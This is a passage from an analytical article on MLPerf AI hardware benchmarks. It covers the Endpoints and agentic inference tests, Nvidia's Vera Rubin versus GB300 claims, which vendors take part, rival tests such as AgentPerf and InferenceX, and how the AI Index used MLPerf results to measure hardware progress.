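The largest change came with v6.0 in April 2026, when five of the eleven tests were new or updated. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) lists the language model GPT-OSS-120B, the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL, a text-to-video model, a new recommender and an interactive scenario for DeepSeek-R1 that requires five times the previous minimum token rate.

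Version 6.1 followed on 16 September with a record 30 submitters, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). One new test times the whole process of answering questions from a document collection. One model turns the question into a list of numbers, a search program finds passages with similar numbers, another model re-ranks them, and a language model writes the answer. A system with fast accelerators can still do badly if the search is slow. The round also added a coding-agent test for small local machines.

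Two interactive tests now allow speculative decoding, in which a system predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in a single pass. Commercial services already did this, so the old rule against it had kept the benchmark slower than real use.

### How MLPerf Endpoints works

LoadGen and the model normally ran together on the submitter's own machine. Most people use language models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, often over a network. MLCommons built Endpoints around that arrangement. A test proceeds as follows:

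1. The submitter gives the test program, or client, the web address of the model's API. The model can run on a server in the same building or in a commercial cloud.
2. The client sends requests at a chosen load, set by the number in progress at once (the concurrency).
3. It records the time to the first token, the throughput of the whole system and the interactivity, which is the tokens per second that each user gets.
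4. The run becomes one point on a chart of throughput against interactivity.
5. The submitter changes the load, usually retunes the system, and runs the test again.
6. The chart joins the best points into a curve made of steps.

The curve slopes downward because users share the machine. With more users, the system can fill larger batches and produce more tokens in total, but each user waits longer.

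The step chart prevents submitters from getting credit for speeds that nobody measured. Suppose a system produces 6,000 tokens a second in total when each user gets 40 a second, and 2,000 when each user gets 80 (invented figures). A straight line between those points would suggest a total of about 4,000 at 60 per user. On the step chart, a buyer who needs 60 per user sees 2,000, the highest measured total that meets the requirement. The system might have reached 4,000 at that speed, or it might have run out of memory.

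A curve can still make a system look better than it would perform in practice, because submitters may change the batch settings and the division of work among chips for every point. A service whose load rises in the day and falls at night would have to reconfigure its machines as the load changed to get the performance shown along the whole curve.

### Rolling results, and what "provisional" means

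MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints* dates the demonstration version, v0.5, to 19 March 2026. AMD, Google, Intel, Krai and Nvidia entered it. Results for v0.7 came out on 28 July and those for v1.0 on 9 November. Submitters can now enter at any time and add points to a curve later, whereas in the older suites they have to wait for the next round.

In July MLCommons added tests based on AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and call other software. A task force of the inference working group, with chairs from Nvidia and Intel, built them with major contributions from AMD. Xu (2026), in *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark*, describes more than 900 recorded sessions with over 30,000 turns. Some are coding tasks, and the rest are business processes designed by Workato, the automation company where Xu works. Real customer traffic would have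 raised privacy problems, so Workato supplied realistic workflows and simulated the requests.

Each turn of a session includes everything before it. NVIDIA (2026) showed in its post on Endpoints that, for the longer sessions in the v1.0 data, the median length grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. A good system keeps its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed and computes only the new part. The 2019 inference rules treated stored answers as cheating, but reusing earlier calculations is much of what this benchmark measures. To catch systems that gain speed by giving worse answers, the test compares the agent's calls to other software with reference values, and a separate run checks whether the model can still solve programming problems.

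A drawback of rolling publication is that figures may change after they are published. In Endpoints, a company can publish a provisional result while peer review is still under way, whereas in the older rounds results stay private until the review ends. A provisional result becomes verified once MLCommons has confirmed it. The "unverified" label applies even to a figure that a company calculates from a verified run. CoreWeave (2026), a cloud company, gave a verified total of 441,740 tokens per second for its DeepSeek-R1 run in v0.7 and marked its own figure of 6,496 tokens per second per GPU as unverified.

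### Working through the Kimi K3 result

Nvidia's main claim from v1.0 concerns Kimi K3, a large open model for agents. It compares Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, with the previous one, GB300, for a service that must give each user at least 50 tokens per second. Koparkar published the figures for both runs:

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in November 2026 | Provisional | Verified |
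| Accelerators | 32 | 48 |
| Requests in progress | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second, per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time to first token (90% of requests) | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | about 410 | about 37 |

Dividing 410 by 37 gives a ratio of about 11, which Nvidia reports as "more than 10x". The ratio depends heavily on which operating points the submitters entered. The Vera Rubin run exceeds the minimum of 50 tokens per second by only 0.4, while the GB300 run exceeds it by 6.2. A GB300 run tuned to land just above 50 could probably have served more users and narrowed the gap. If the buyer needed 51 tokens per second, the Vera Rubin run would no longer qualify, and a more lightly loaded one would have to take its place. Such adjustments could change the ratio, but the lead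 is too large for them to reverse it.

Nvidia's other figures vary for a similar reason. Its summary of all three models in v1.0 gives gains of 5 to 10 times per kilowatt. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) had reported gains of up to 30 times in August, based on Nvidia's own measurements on a different set of coding sessions.

Koparkar also describes the Kimi K3 comparison as being "at the same response speed". Both systems meet the same minimum, but Vera Rubin's users could wait about twice as long for the first token. Nvidia calls the kilowatt figures "provisioned" power, which normally means the supply set aside for a system rather than measured use.

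### Who takes part

Google, Intel and Nvidia supplied the results of the first round in 2018. Nvidia's platform was the only one to appear in every test of two recent rounds, Training v5.1 and v6.1. About 80% of the closed-division entries in Training v6.1 ran on Nvidia chips, and partners such as cloud companies and server makers submitted most of those entries. Nvidia counts 291 MLPerf wins since 2018, nine times as many as all other submitters combined. That total is partly due to Nvidia entering so many tests, since a company that enters every test will sometimes face little competition.

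**AMD** backed MLPerf at its launch but didn't submit its own training results until v5.0 in 2025, although other companies had already entered machines with AMD chips. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reported that AMD's MI325X matched Nvidia's H200, an older chip, at fine-tuning a language model. AMD (2026) announced that v6.0 included its first training results on several linked servers.

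In Inference v6.0 AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1, the test on which Nvidia posted its strongest figures. An AMD representative told taekim, in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, that the company intended to enter it in future, which doesn't explain why it skipped the test in v6.0. AMD did enter it in v6.1, five months later, and its cluster of 512 MI355X accelerators had the highest DeepSeek-R1 throughput in both the offline and server scenarios, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 entries used 288 accelerators, so the result shows that AMD can make a very large system work, but it doesn't show that AMD's chip is faster.

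**Intel** has moved to a different market. In both inference rounds of 2026 it entered workstation graphics cards and Xeon processors that ran models without an accelerator. Intel presents these as products for offices and local sites, which in effect explains why it isn't competing with Nvidia's racks. More than half of the v6.0 inference entries also used a Xeon as the host processor.

**Google's** reasons for entering or skipping rounds are less clear. It entered its Trillium TPU in Inference v5.0 in April 2025 and in one training test, image generation, that June. It entered no TPU in Inference v5.1 or v6.0, although its newer Ironwood chip was out by v6.0. The newsletter writer taekim interprets this as a decision not to compete with Nvidia, but the article includes no explanation from Google.

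Google is listed as a participant in the Endpoints demonstration of March 2026 and in Training v6.0, but the listings alone don't show which chips it used, because Google rents out Nvidia GPUs as well as its own TPUs. In Training v6.1, Google (2026) published ten results, some on its Ironwood TPU and some on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell. These returned the TPU to the training results but don't fill the gap in TPU inference results.

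The 24 submitters to Training v6.0 did not include Amazon, Cerebras, Groq, Huawei or any other Chinese maker of accelerators. Cerebras was absent even though its name was on the 2018 call for entries. All the accelerators in Inference v6.0 came from AMD, Intel and Nvidia.

Huawei may be absent because it has been on a US export-control list since 2019, which limits it to MLCommons' open projects. We can only guess at the other companies' reasons. A company that rents out its chips mainly through its own cloud has less use for a public ranking than one that sells them to server makers, and a start-up may not want to spare the engineers. The first guess would fit Amazon, but it would fit Google almost as well, and Google still enters. A company's absence is weak evidence that its chips are slow, but it does limit the ranking, since the "fastest" chip in MLPerf is only the fastest among those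 entered.

### Rival tests

Two research firms now run their own tests of inference hardware, and Nvidia cites both alongside its MLPerf results. One of them, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models and services, published the first results of its AgentPerf test on 12 June 2026. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that the test replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns and measures how many agents a system can serve at a fixed standard of speed. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the easiest standard is 20 tokens per second and the hardest is 180, each with a limit on the wait for the first token. The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses the standard, then narrows the range to find the highest number that passes.

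This gives a buyer a more direct answer than an Endpoints curve but fewer choices, because the organisers pick the speeds. AgentPerf also keeps its full set of sessions private and gives vendors only a sample to tune on, while anyone can download the workloads of the MLPerf agent test.

The other big difference is that Artificial Analysis runs every system itself instead of leaving that to the vendors. If a vendor sends no settings, Artificial Analysis writes them, so a chip maker can't keep a product out of the ranking by not taking part. But the ranking may then compare a system tuned by its maker's engineers with an outsider's first attempt at tuning another. In the launch results, Nvidia had tuned the B300 and GB300 systems, while Artificial Analysis had set up AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's older H200. It warned that those two might have more room to improve.

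InferenceX, from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, includes a test that also replays agent sessions. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, the test measures delay, throughput, the reuse of earlier calculations and cost, but not whether the agent finished its task. Cost is the main addition, since MLPerf publishes no prices. A "cost per token" in an advertisement that cites MLPerf is therefore the vendor's own calculation.

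Efficiency figures from these tests are not comparable because they measure power differently. AgentPerf ranks systems by agents per megawatt, but counts only the measured power of the accelerators and their memory, excluding the other processors, the network and the cooling. MLPerf's Power results cover the whole system, and Nvidia's Kimi K3 ratio uses provisioned power.

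## What the results show about hardware progress

MLPerf's results go back to 2018, so people also use them to measure how fast AI hardware is improving. The best-known example is the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* lists among its main findings that the time needed to train an image classifier had improved by 94.4% since 2018. That figure doesn't match the report's own data, and better chips explain only part of the gain.

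### Which editions of the AI Index used MLPerf

At least three editions of the AI Index drew on MLPerf: *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the 2022 edition and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023). The hardware sections of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) use data from the research group Epoch AI instead. Whether Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) used MLPerf is unconfirmed. Its research chapter has no hardware section, but the 2022 and 2023 editions put theirs outside the research chapter.

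| Edition | What it took from MLPerf | Main hardware finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Best time and spread of times for ImageNet; size of the best system | Best time fell from 6.2 minutes to 47 seconds |
| 2022 | Best times for eight tasks; accelerator counts | Image classification about 27 times faster than in 2018 |
| 2023 | Best times for seven tasks; accelerator counts; inference throughput for four tasks | Image classification and object detection about 32 times faster than in 2018 |
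| 2025 | Nothing in the hardware section | Peak chip speed grew about 43% a year from 2008 to 2024 |
| 2026 | Nothing in the hardware section | World AI computing capacity grew about 3.3 times a year from 2022 |

The 94.4% comes from the list of takeaways at the front of the 2022 edition. The figure to use is a 96.3% cut, based on the corresponding chapter's best times of 6.2 minutes in 2018 and 13.8 seconds in 2021. That cut makes training 27 times faster, compared with 18 times for a 94.4% cut.

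The same takeaway includes a 63.6% fall in the cost of training an image classifier since 2018, but this is not an MLPerf finding, because MLPerf publishes no prices. The chart behind the claim uses a 93% accuracy target, which belongs to DAWNBench, the Stanford competition that preceded MLPerf, and the 2021 edition credits its version of the chart to DAWNBench. A 63.6% fall to the 2021 cost of $4.59 implies a starting cost of about $12.60, the price of a DAWNBench entry recorded in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). The 2017 cost was $1,112.60, so nearly all of the drop from 2017 to 2021 happened within about a year, while entrants were free to change the model. Over the next three years the cost fell by a factor of 2.7.

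Stanford HAI also counted accelerators. By the end of 2021 the fastest systems used 1,785 on average, about seven times as many as in 2018, while the average for all entrants had grown 3.5 times. The 2022 edition attributes the falling times to "stronger underlying hardware systems", which is true only if "stronger" includes "larger". Dividing the 27-fold gain by seven leaves roughly a fourfold gain per accelerator. (This is crude, because the sevenfold figure is an average over all the tests.)

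By the 2023 edition, the pace had slowed a little. The best training time for image classification was 0.19 minutes (about 11 seconds), and the best time for the lighter object-detection test was still 0.34 minutes. For inference, Stanford HAI found that the highest offline throughput had more than doubled since 2020 on image and language tasks but had risen only about 23% on recommendation.

### Comparisons with Moore's law

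The AI Index comes closest to an outside analysis of the long series of results, although MLCommons supplied data for the 2022 edition. MLCommons itself prefers to measure progress against Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

The best MLPerf results improved 6.8 to 11 times between the early rounds and June 2021, while higher transistor density would have slightly more than doubled performance, according to *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore's Law* (2022), an article reposted by BINUS University. David Kanter, then executive director of MLCommons, said in the article that MLPerf results had "managed to dramatically outstrip Moore's Law". The article attributes the difference to software and to the design of processors and whole computers. In the next round, v1.1, the best results improved by up to another 2.3 times.

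MLCommons still compares MLPerf results with Moore's law. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025), performance on two generative AI tests improved faster between v5.0 and v5.1 than Moore's law would predict. Those rounds were five months apart, so performance only had to improve by more than about 16% to beat a doubling every two years.

A bigger problem is that Moore's law describes a single chip, while an MLPerf time measures a whole system, so a company can beat the law by using more chips. Companies have been doing so. MLCommons (2025) reported that the number of multi-node systems (those that link several servers) rose more than 1.8 times between v4.1 and v5.0. The comparison is good evidence that AI systems have improved faster than transistor counts, but it doesn't establish that individual chips have.

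### What goes into a record time

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* lists four things that lower the dollar cost of training: better algorithms, faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip's capacity. MLPerf's closed division removes most of the effect of better algorithms by fixing the model and the training method. Scores are in minutes, so cloud prices don't affect them, but they do depend on how many chips the submitter could obtain and on any changes to the rules.

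The first two training rounds, v0.5 and v0.6, were six months apart and used the same underlying hardware, so comparing them shows how results changed without new chips. Mattson and colleagues found that the fastest 16-chip entries became 1.3 times faster on average. Both better software and rule changes contributed. For large minibatches, v0.6 allowed ResNet-50 entries to use LARS, a different method of turning errors into corrections. The organisers also improved the design of GNMT, one of the translation models. Entries became faster even though three of the five tests in the comparison had higher quality targets. ResNet-50, for example, had to reach 75.9% accuracy instead of 74.9%.

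Over the same six months, the number of chips in the fastest systems grew by a factor of 5.5. Mattson and colleagues call this the average in their text but the maximum in a caption, so the typical increase may have been smaller. A reader who followed only the record times would have seen rapid progress, even though the chips themselves did not change.

### Three examples in accelerator-minutes

A simple correction is to multiply the number of accelerators by the minutes they ran. The result, in accelerator-minutes, is the machine time the job used.

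| Test | Entry | Accelerators | Minutes | Accelerator-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Best of v5.1 | 5,120 | 10 | 51,200 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Best of v6.0 | 8,192 | 7.07 | about 57,900 |
| FLUX.1 | Best of v5.1 | 1,152 | 12.5 | 14,400 |
| FLUX.1 | Best of v6.0 | 512 | 17.1 | about 8,760 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300, v6.1 | 1,024 | 8.03 | about 8,220 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Vera Rubin, v6.1 | 1,024 | 4.14 | about 4,240 |

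The record time for Llama 3.1 405B fell by 29%, but the winning system had 60% more GPUs and used 13% more accelerator-minutes. Rounding doesn't explain the increase, because even a 10.5-minute run on the earlier system would have used 53,760 accelerator-minutes, still fewer than the winning run.

The chips had not become worse. Machine time tends to rise with system size, as it did in the 2018 entries, so the extra GPUs could easily hide a real improvement in each one.

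The best time for FLUX.1, the image-generation test, rose by more than a third in v6.0. This doesn't mean that progress reversed, because the fastest entry had fewer than half as many GPUs as its predecessor, and machine time fell by 39%. Some of that fall must come from the smaller cluster, which wastes less, so 39% probably overstates the improvement in the hardware and software.

Results from different rounds are also comparable only if the test stayed the same. Llama 3.1 405B and FLUX.1 were in the suite in both v5.1 and v6.0, but a test can change while keeping the same model name. For example, the quality target for ResNet-50 rose in v0.6. Comparing results therefore requires checking the quality targets and permitted settings for both rounds.

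The DeepSeek-V3 comparison avoids both problems, since the two entries come from the same round and have the same number of GPUs. NVIDIA gives the two times in a summary that it labels as AI-generated, and the main text has a table with a matching ratio of 2. Vera Rubin's advantage was smaller on the other six tests:

| Test | GPUs in each system | Vera Rubin's gain per GPU over GB300 |
|---|---|---|
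| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 1,024 | 2.0× |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5× |
| FLUX.1 | 72 | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.5 397B reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4 recommendation | 128 | 1.4× |

Nvidia's headline figure for Vera Rubin is a speedup of "up to 2x", but the median is 1.5x. Both figures compare platforms rather than chips alone, because Vera Rubin also has faster links between GPUs, newer network cards and different software. When Nvidia went from 256 to 1,024 GPUs on DeepSeek-V3, Vera Rubin kept more than 97% of its efficiency, partly because of the network, so four times the hardware did at least 3.88 times the work.

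Software for a new platform also tends to improve after launch. Nvidia has rerun three of the tests on Vera Rubin with newer software and reported shorter times, which are unverified. The first comparison between an old, well-tuned system and a new one may therefore understate how much faster the new one will eventually be.

Nvidia set the round's fastest DeepSeek-V3 time with 10,240 GPUs of the older GB300 type, not the new Vera Rubin platform. A chart of record times would leave out Vera Rubin on the test where it had its largest advantage.

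### Why there is no single line from 2018 to 2026

With the original tests all gone, no record from 2018 has a counterpart in 2026. Llama 3.1 405B lasted only three rounds.

Statisticians who track consumer prices face a similar problem when products are discontinued, and they solve it by chaining. As a hypothetical example, if systems become 1.5 times faster on an old test in its last year and 1.4 times faster on its replacement the next year, multiplying these figures gives a speedup of 2.1 times over the two years.

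A chained index works only if the gain on one test approximates the gain on the other. Vera Rubin's gains ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across models in a single round, which suggests that the approximation is often poor. New tests also tend to reward early tuning, because engineers find the easy improvements first. Each test added to the suite would bring more of these early gains, and the index would count them all as progress.

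MLCommons more cautiously restarts the trendline in its Moore's law chart each time it introduces a test. The chart can show whether results on each test are improving quickly, but not the total improvement over the whole period. These breaks may be one reason the AI Index moved to Epoch AI's data, which cover chips back to 2008.

Old tests can also stop being informative before MLPerf retires them. When training ResNet-50 takes 11 seconds on thousands of chips, much of the challenge is coordinating the chips, a problem few people who train image classifiers have.

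### Minutes in the benchmark, months in practice

Meta took about 90 days to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to Stanford HAI. The MLPerf test named after the model took about seven minutes in v6.0 and covers only a tiny part of that training.

MLPerf times usually fall, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an estimate that training runs for the most advanced models have been lengthening by a factor of 1.4 each year. AlexNet, an influential image classifier, took five or six days to train in 2012. AI companies have mostly used faster machines to train larger models on more data rather than to finish sooner.

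MLPerf measures how fast a large cluster is when it is working, but gives little information about how much of the time it works, because the runs are so short. Suppose part of a cluster fails every three hours on average, and each failure stops the job. A seven-minute run has about a 4% chance of being interrupted, and MLPerf discards the slowest run anyway. A 90-day run would be interrupted around 720 times. The time lost would depend on how often the system saves its work and how quickly it restarts, neither of which matters much in seven minutes. This failure rate is invented, but any plausible one leads to the same conclusion.

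Speed over short runs still matters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* argues that researchers who wait seconds instead of hours can try more ideas, and riskier ones. Much of the work at an AI company is smaller experiments, and a benchmark lasting minutes is fairly realistic for those.

### Who enters, and what the scores omit

Companies choose which MLPerf tests to enter, in which round and with what size of system, and they can stay out when they expect to look bad, so the results are not a random sample of the world's hardware. Kanter told VentureBeat that "all of the results are submitted to say something", and that part of the exercise is working out what. When the best time on a test doesn't improve, the reason may be only that nobody tried to beat it. The 2022 AI Index has a single point for reinforcement learning, at 13.57 minutes, because no one registered a faster time in 2020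 or 2021.

Averages also depend on which systems companies choose to enter. The mean number of accelerators per entry fell from 337 in December 2021 to 211 in November 2022, while the average for the fastest systems rose slightly to 1,859. The overall mean probably fell because companies entered more small systems, not because typical AI clusters were shrinking.

Missing prices are a more serious gap, because a system that is twice as fast but three times as expensive is worse value for most buyers. Accelerator-minutes don't help, since they count a cheap chip and an expensive one equally. Mattson and colleagues describe a "cloud-scale" score, calculated from a rented system's processors, memory and accelerators, which closely tracked the prices of three large cloud providers. Reporting it was optional in the first two rounds. MLPerf's founders saw no common measure of cost for machines that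 a company buys or that are not yet on sale.

Power measurement is optional. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a faster system does more with each unit of energy or draws more power. Some of the 1.5-fold gain from GB300 to Vera Rubin could come from a higher power draw, but the training times don't show how much.

### Better evidence than peak speed

Despite these faults, MLPerf results are better than peak chip speeds, the usual alternative, for showing what most people want to know, which is how much faster real work gets done. The 2025 AI Index plots the peak speeds of Nvidia's chips, including the V100. One highly tuned 2018 entry could use the V100's peak speed for only a small part of its running time. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the speed of the network between GPUs is "equally critical" but says that data on it are limited. The time for an MLPerf run on a thousand GPUs depends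 on the network, the memory and the software, and it counts only if the model reaches the required quality.

Peak figures exist for every chip whose maker publishes a data sheet, including chips from companies that never enter MLPerf, and their meaning doesn't change when a committee replaces a test. They are the better source for the growth of raw chip speed since 2008, and the AI Index's switch was reasonable. But MLPerf is much stronger evidence for comparing two systems at the same time, on the same test and at the same size.

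MLPerf also publishes most of the information needed to correct misleading impressions from its headline results. Each training entry includes its code, the number of processors and accelerators, and a log with time stamps, settings and the model's quality at regular intervals. Anyone can use these to work out whether a faster time came from fewer passes over the data, quicker passes or a bigger machine, whereas data sheets provide no comparable information for the peak speeds they list.
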